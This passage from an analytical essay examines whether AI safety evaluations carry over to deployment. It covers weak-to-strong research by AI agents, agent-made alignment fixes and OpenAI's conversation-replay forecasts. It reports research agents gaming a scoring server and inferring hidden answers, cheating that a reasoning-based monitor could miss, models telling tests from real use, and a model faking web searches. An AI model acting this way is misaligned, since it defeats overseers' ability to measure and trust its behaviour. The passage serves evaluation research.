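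Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*, argues that the study's biases favour game theory, so role-play's true advantage is larger than the results suggest. He has a stake in the method, since he and his colleagues supplied four of the original conflicts and their role-play results. A replication by researchers with no such stake, using conflicts that are still undecided, would be more convincing.

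Still, this is much better evidence than the stories about wargames, because it includes the failures too. It also suggests that how people respond to one another is the part of a game most likely to match reality. The role-plays had to reproduce only that, whereas the naval games were wrong mainly about weapons and how people would use them. Human judges' reactions to arguments in an oversight experiment are probably also realistic. But Green's students stood in for other people, and no comparable evidence shows that a student, or a current AI model, can stand in for a misaligned AI.

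### Moving a method to new data and a larger model

AI researchers can check some of their results faster than generals can, by trying a method outside the experiment where they found it. The automated weak-to-strong study by Wen and colleagues is especially useful because the researchers did this several times and reported the disappointing results too.

The strong model was about eight times the size of the weak model that supervised it. The task was to predict which of two chat answers people prefer. Nine AI agents worked in isolated workspaces, each with a different, deliberately vague starting idea, and shared their findings with one another. A separate server held the correct answers and returned a PGR score for each set of predictions. The agents raised the best PGR from 0.23 to 0.97 in a total of 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

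The agents also found exploits the researchers had not predicted. Some relied on patterns in the data. In the coding task, for example, an agent worked out which solutions came from the same AI model and which models were usually right. Other agents tried many random variations and kept the one that scored best, or used the server's feedback to infer some of the hidden answers. When the researchers blocked one exploit, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

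The researchers had taken a common precaution against such tricks by testing on data that differed from the training data (an out-of-distribution test). They used problems from a different competition for mathematics and harder problems for code. This kind of test exposes a shortcut only if the new data lack the pattern it relies on, and some of the exploits passed because their patterns were still present. For example, a model that writes better code than its rivals on problems of medium difficulty probably does so on hard problems too, so an agent that merely recognises that model's style will keep scoring well.

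The transfer from chat to mathematics and code was a better test. The researchers could adjust an idea's settings but not its method. The leading idea scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which suggests that its success did not depend only on a quirk of the chat data. Even the lower score was twice the best human result.

Transfer to a commercial model went worst, with a half-point gain that could be noise. The method that the researchers tried on Claude Sonnet 4 treats the weak teacher's labels as evidence that may be wrong. Before any training, it asks the strong model which of two answers is better and combines that opinion with the teacher's. Suppose the teacher prefers answer A and is right 60% of the time, while the strong model gives answer B a 90% chance of being better. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A is better is

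(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) ≈ 14%

so the method changes the label to B. If the strong model gives B only a 52% chance, the same calculation puts A at 58%, and the teacher's label stands whether or not it is right.

Wen and colleagues explain the failure similarly. On the production data, the preferences they drew from the model were too weak to correct many labels. They had made the model choose A or B immediately, and letting it reason first might have revealed stronger preferences. More generally, they think the agents' ideas exploit features of particular data and models, and will work elsewhere only if those features are present.

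Anthropic's summary says that the trial used the agents' most effective method, but the detailed account describes that method as one of the top performers, with a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task. The best method may therefore never have been tested at that scale. The gain on Claude also cannot be compared directly with the earlier PGR, because it is measured in points on a different evaluation.

### Searching on the production model itself

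The later study by Chen and colleagues, in which AI agents reduced ten alignment failures, approached the problem differently. Anthropic reports its results as the share of the safety gap that a method closes:

share closed = (score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. Their best methods also improved scores on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on Petri, an automated tool that puts a model through adversarial conversations. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents developed them on. This is encouraging evidence of transfer, although 4.7 times is modest compared with the size difference between a small research model and a leading commercial one.

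The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions. The best needed only about 2,000 training examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

This trial's success is not directly comparable to the failure of the trial on Claude Sonnet 4, because the two tested different things. In the earlier study, researchers took an idea that agents had found on small models and applied it to a large one. In the later study, the agent searched on the large model from the start, so it could keep whatever worked there. Searching on the large model avoids the problem of transfer between models, so developers may well prefer it. But it cannot help with the target problem if the scores stop being reliable.

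The comparison with the released model is also limited because Anthropic's normal training has to address many problems that these benchmarks don't measure, while Sonnet could focus on the scores. Anthropic also acknowledges that Petri and similar tests are only proxies for real-world misalignment, and that the researchers did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training. An AI monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts (2.4%). It relied largely on the agents revealing these attempts in their reasoning, so it might have missed cheating by a more secretive agent.

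### Replaying real conversations

None of these trials compares a test score with how a model behaved after people began to use it. Researchers at OpenAI made that comparison in July 2026, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Their method works as follows:

1. They take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with an older model, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
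2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An AI grader checks each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool.
4. The share of replies with each kind of misbehaviour becomes the forecast for the new model.
5. After release, the same grader checks the new model's real conversations, and the researchers compare the two rates.

The forecasts covered GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and gave 60 pairs of predicted and actual rates. On a log scale, the correlation between the two was 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. A log scale compares ratios, so predicting 10 cases when there are 20 is as large an error as predicting 50 when there are 100.

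This correlation is impressive but easy to overinterpret. If every forecast were exactly a third of the true rate, the correlation would still be 1. Some kinds of misbehaviour are also around a hundred times more common than others, so forecasts can correlate highly with the true rates just by getting that order right, and a developer usually knows the order already from the previous model.

The researchers therefore compared their method with two simpler forecasts. One used OpenAI's existing test, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When the real rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, and the existing test did so in 7.

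The other simple forecast, that nothing would change, was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the replay method came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. These four categories show why, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's actual rate (the "no change" forecast) | Replay forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate | Closer forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
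| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 | Replay |
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 | Replay |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | No change |
| Self-harm | 5.0 | 5.5 | 3.7 | No change |

Replay did better than the simpler forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Replay has its own errors, which outweigh its benefits when the new model behaves much like the old one. A developer cannot know beforehand which rates will change that much, and so cannot rely on a success rate of 8 in 11. But developers most need warning of large changes, so replay seems worth using alongside the simpler forecast.

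The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. The researchers then replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, which removed any difference in what users asked. Most of the error remained, so it came mainly from differences between the test software and the real system. Without those differences, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers found this artifact only because they had a real outcome to compare with.

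The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, but the researchers registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release. After the release, they improved the method and registered new forecasts before looking at the results. The original forecasts were not significantly better than the existing test (p = 0.13), while the revised ones were (p = 0.006). After seeing the results, the researchers found and corrected two mistakes in their analysis, and both corrections made their method look worse. The final comparison with the existing test gave p = 0.047, which they say should not count as confirmation.

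Outsiders can use a rougher version of the method with public data. When the researchers replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations.

### Behaviour that replay cannot check

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. For ordinary chat, replay makes it harder for models to tell that they are being tested. When OpenAI's researchers asked an AI model to identify tests, it flagged 99% to 100% of transcripts from traditional evaluations and about 5% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

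Simulations can easily miss rare failures. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has less than a 10% chance of containing even one example. Researchers can sample more of the risky conversations and correct for the oversampling afterwards, but they have to know which conversations are risky. If a new model can do something that no earlier model could, old conversations may contain no opportunity for it to do so.

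Replay also cannot validate forecasts of misbehaviour that the grader fails to recognise. Suppose a model deceives users in 50 of every 100,000 replies, and the grader catches one case in ten. The simulation will predict 5 cases per 100,000 and the check after release will find 5, so the forecast will look accurate even though it misses 90% of the deception. The match shows that the grader labels replies similarly before and after release, not that its labels are correct. This is a minor worry for hate speech, because people can check the labels. But the target problem involves deception too subtle for people to detect, and a high correlation between predicted and measured rates does not show that the grader catches it.

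Agents that use tools are harder to simulate than chatbots, because their actions change files and websites outside the conversation. To simulate OpenAI's internal coding agents, the researchers had another AI model imitate the tools' responses. Given the original code and records of past responses, this model produced runs that an AI judge could not tell from real ones. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's work with GPT-5.4 itself, it misbehaved at rates similar to the real ones. This is a good start, but it tests the simulation on a model whose behaviour was already known. Accurate forecasts about chat are not enough, because serious incidents such as Mythos 5's attack on outsiders arise in long tasks that involve tools.

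### Which links have been checked

Researchers have found that some methods discovered on one set of tasks work on others, that some fixes carry over to moderately larger models, and that replayed conversations give useful forecasts of common misbehaviour in chat. In Green's experiments, people in a role-play often reproduced other people's decisions. Each set of results also included clear failures, which makes the results more believable and shows that transfer has to be tested each time.

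All these checks depended on someone being able to recognise the right result afterwards. The comparisons that matter most for scalable oversight have mostly not been made. No study seems to have compared the accuracy of judges in a debate experiment with that of people who use debate to review AI work in a company. Nor has anyone shown that a tool's success rate on model organisms predicts its success on models that became misaligned by accident. Testing this would require a collection of accidentally misaligned models whose flaws are known.

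Developers could partly check whether debate experiments predict the results of real reviews by using an experiment to forecast how many errors their reviewers will miss. Some months later, when some of the consequences are known, experts would closely re-examine a random sample of the reviewers' decisions. If the forecast was that reviewers would miss 10% of errors and the experts found that they had missed 30%, the developer would know that the experiment was too easy, and by roughly how much. This would work only for errors that experts can eventually recognise. For other errors, there is no outcome to compare with the forecast, so developers still have to rely on an argument for why the method works.
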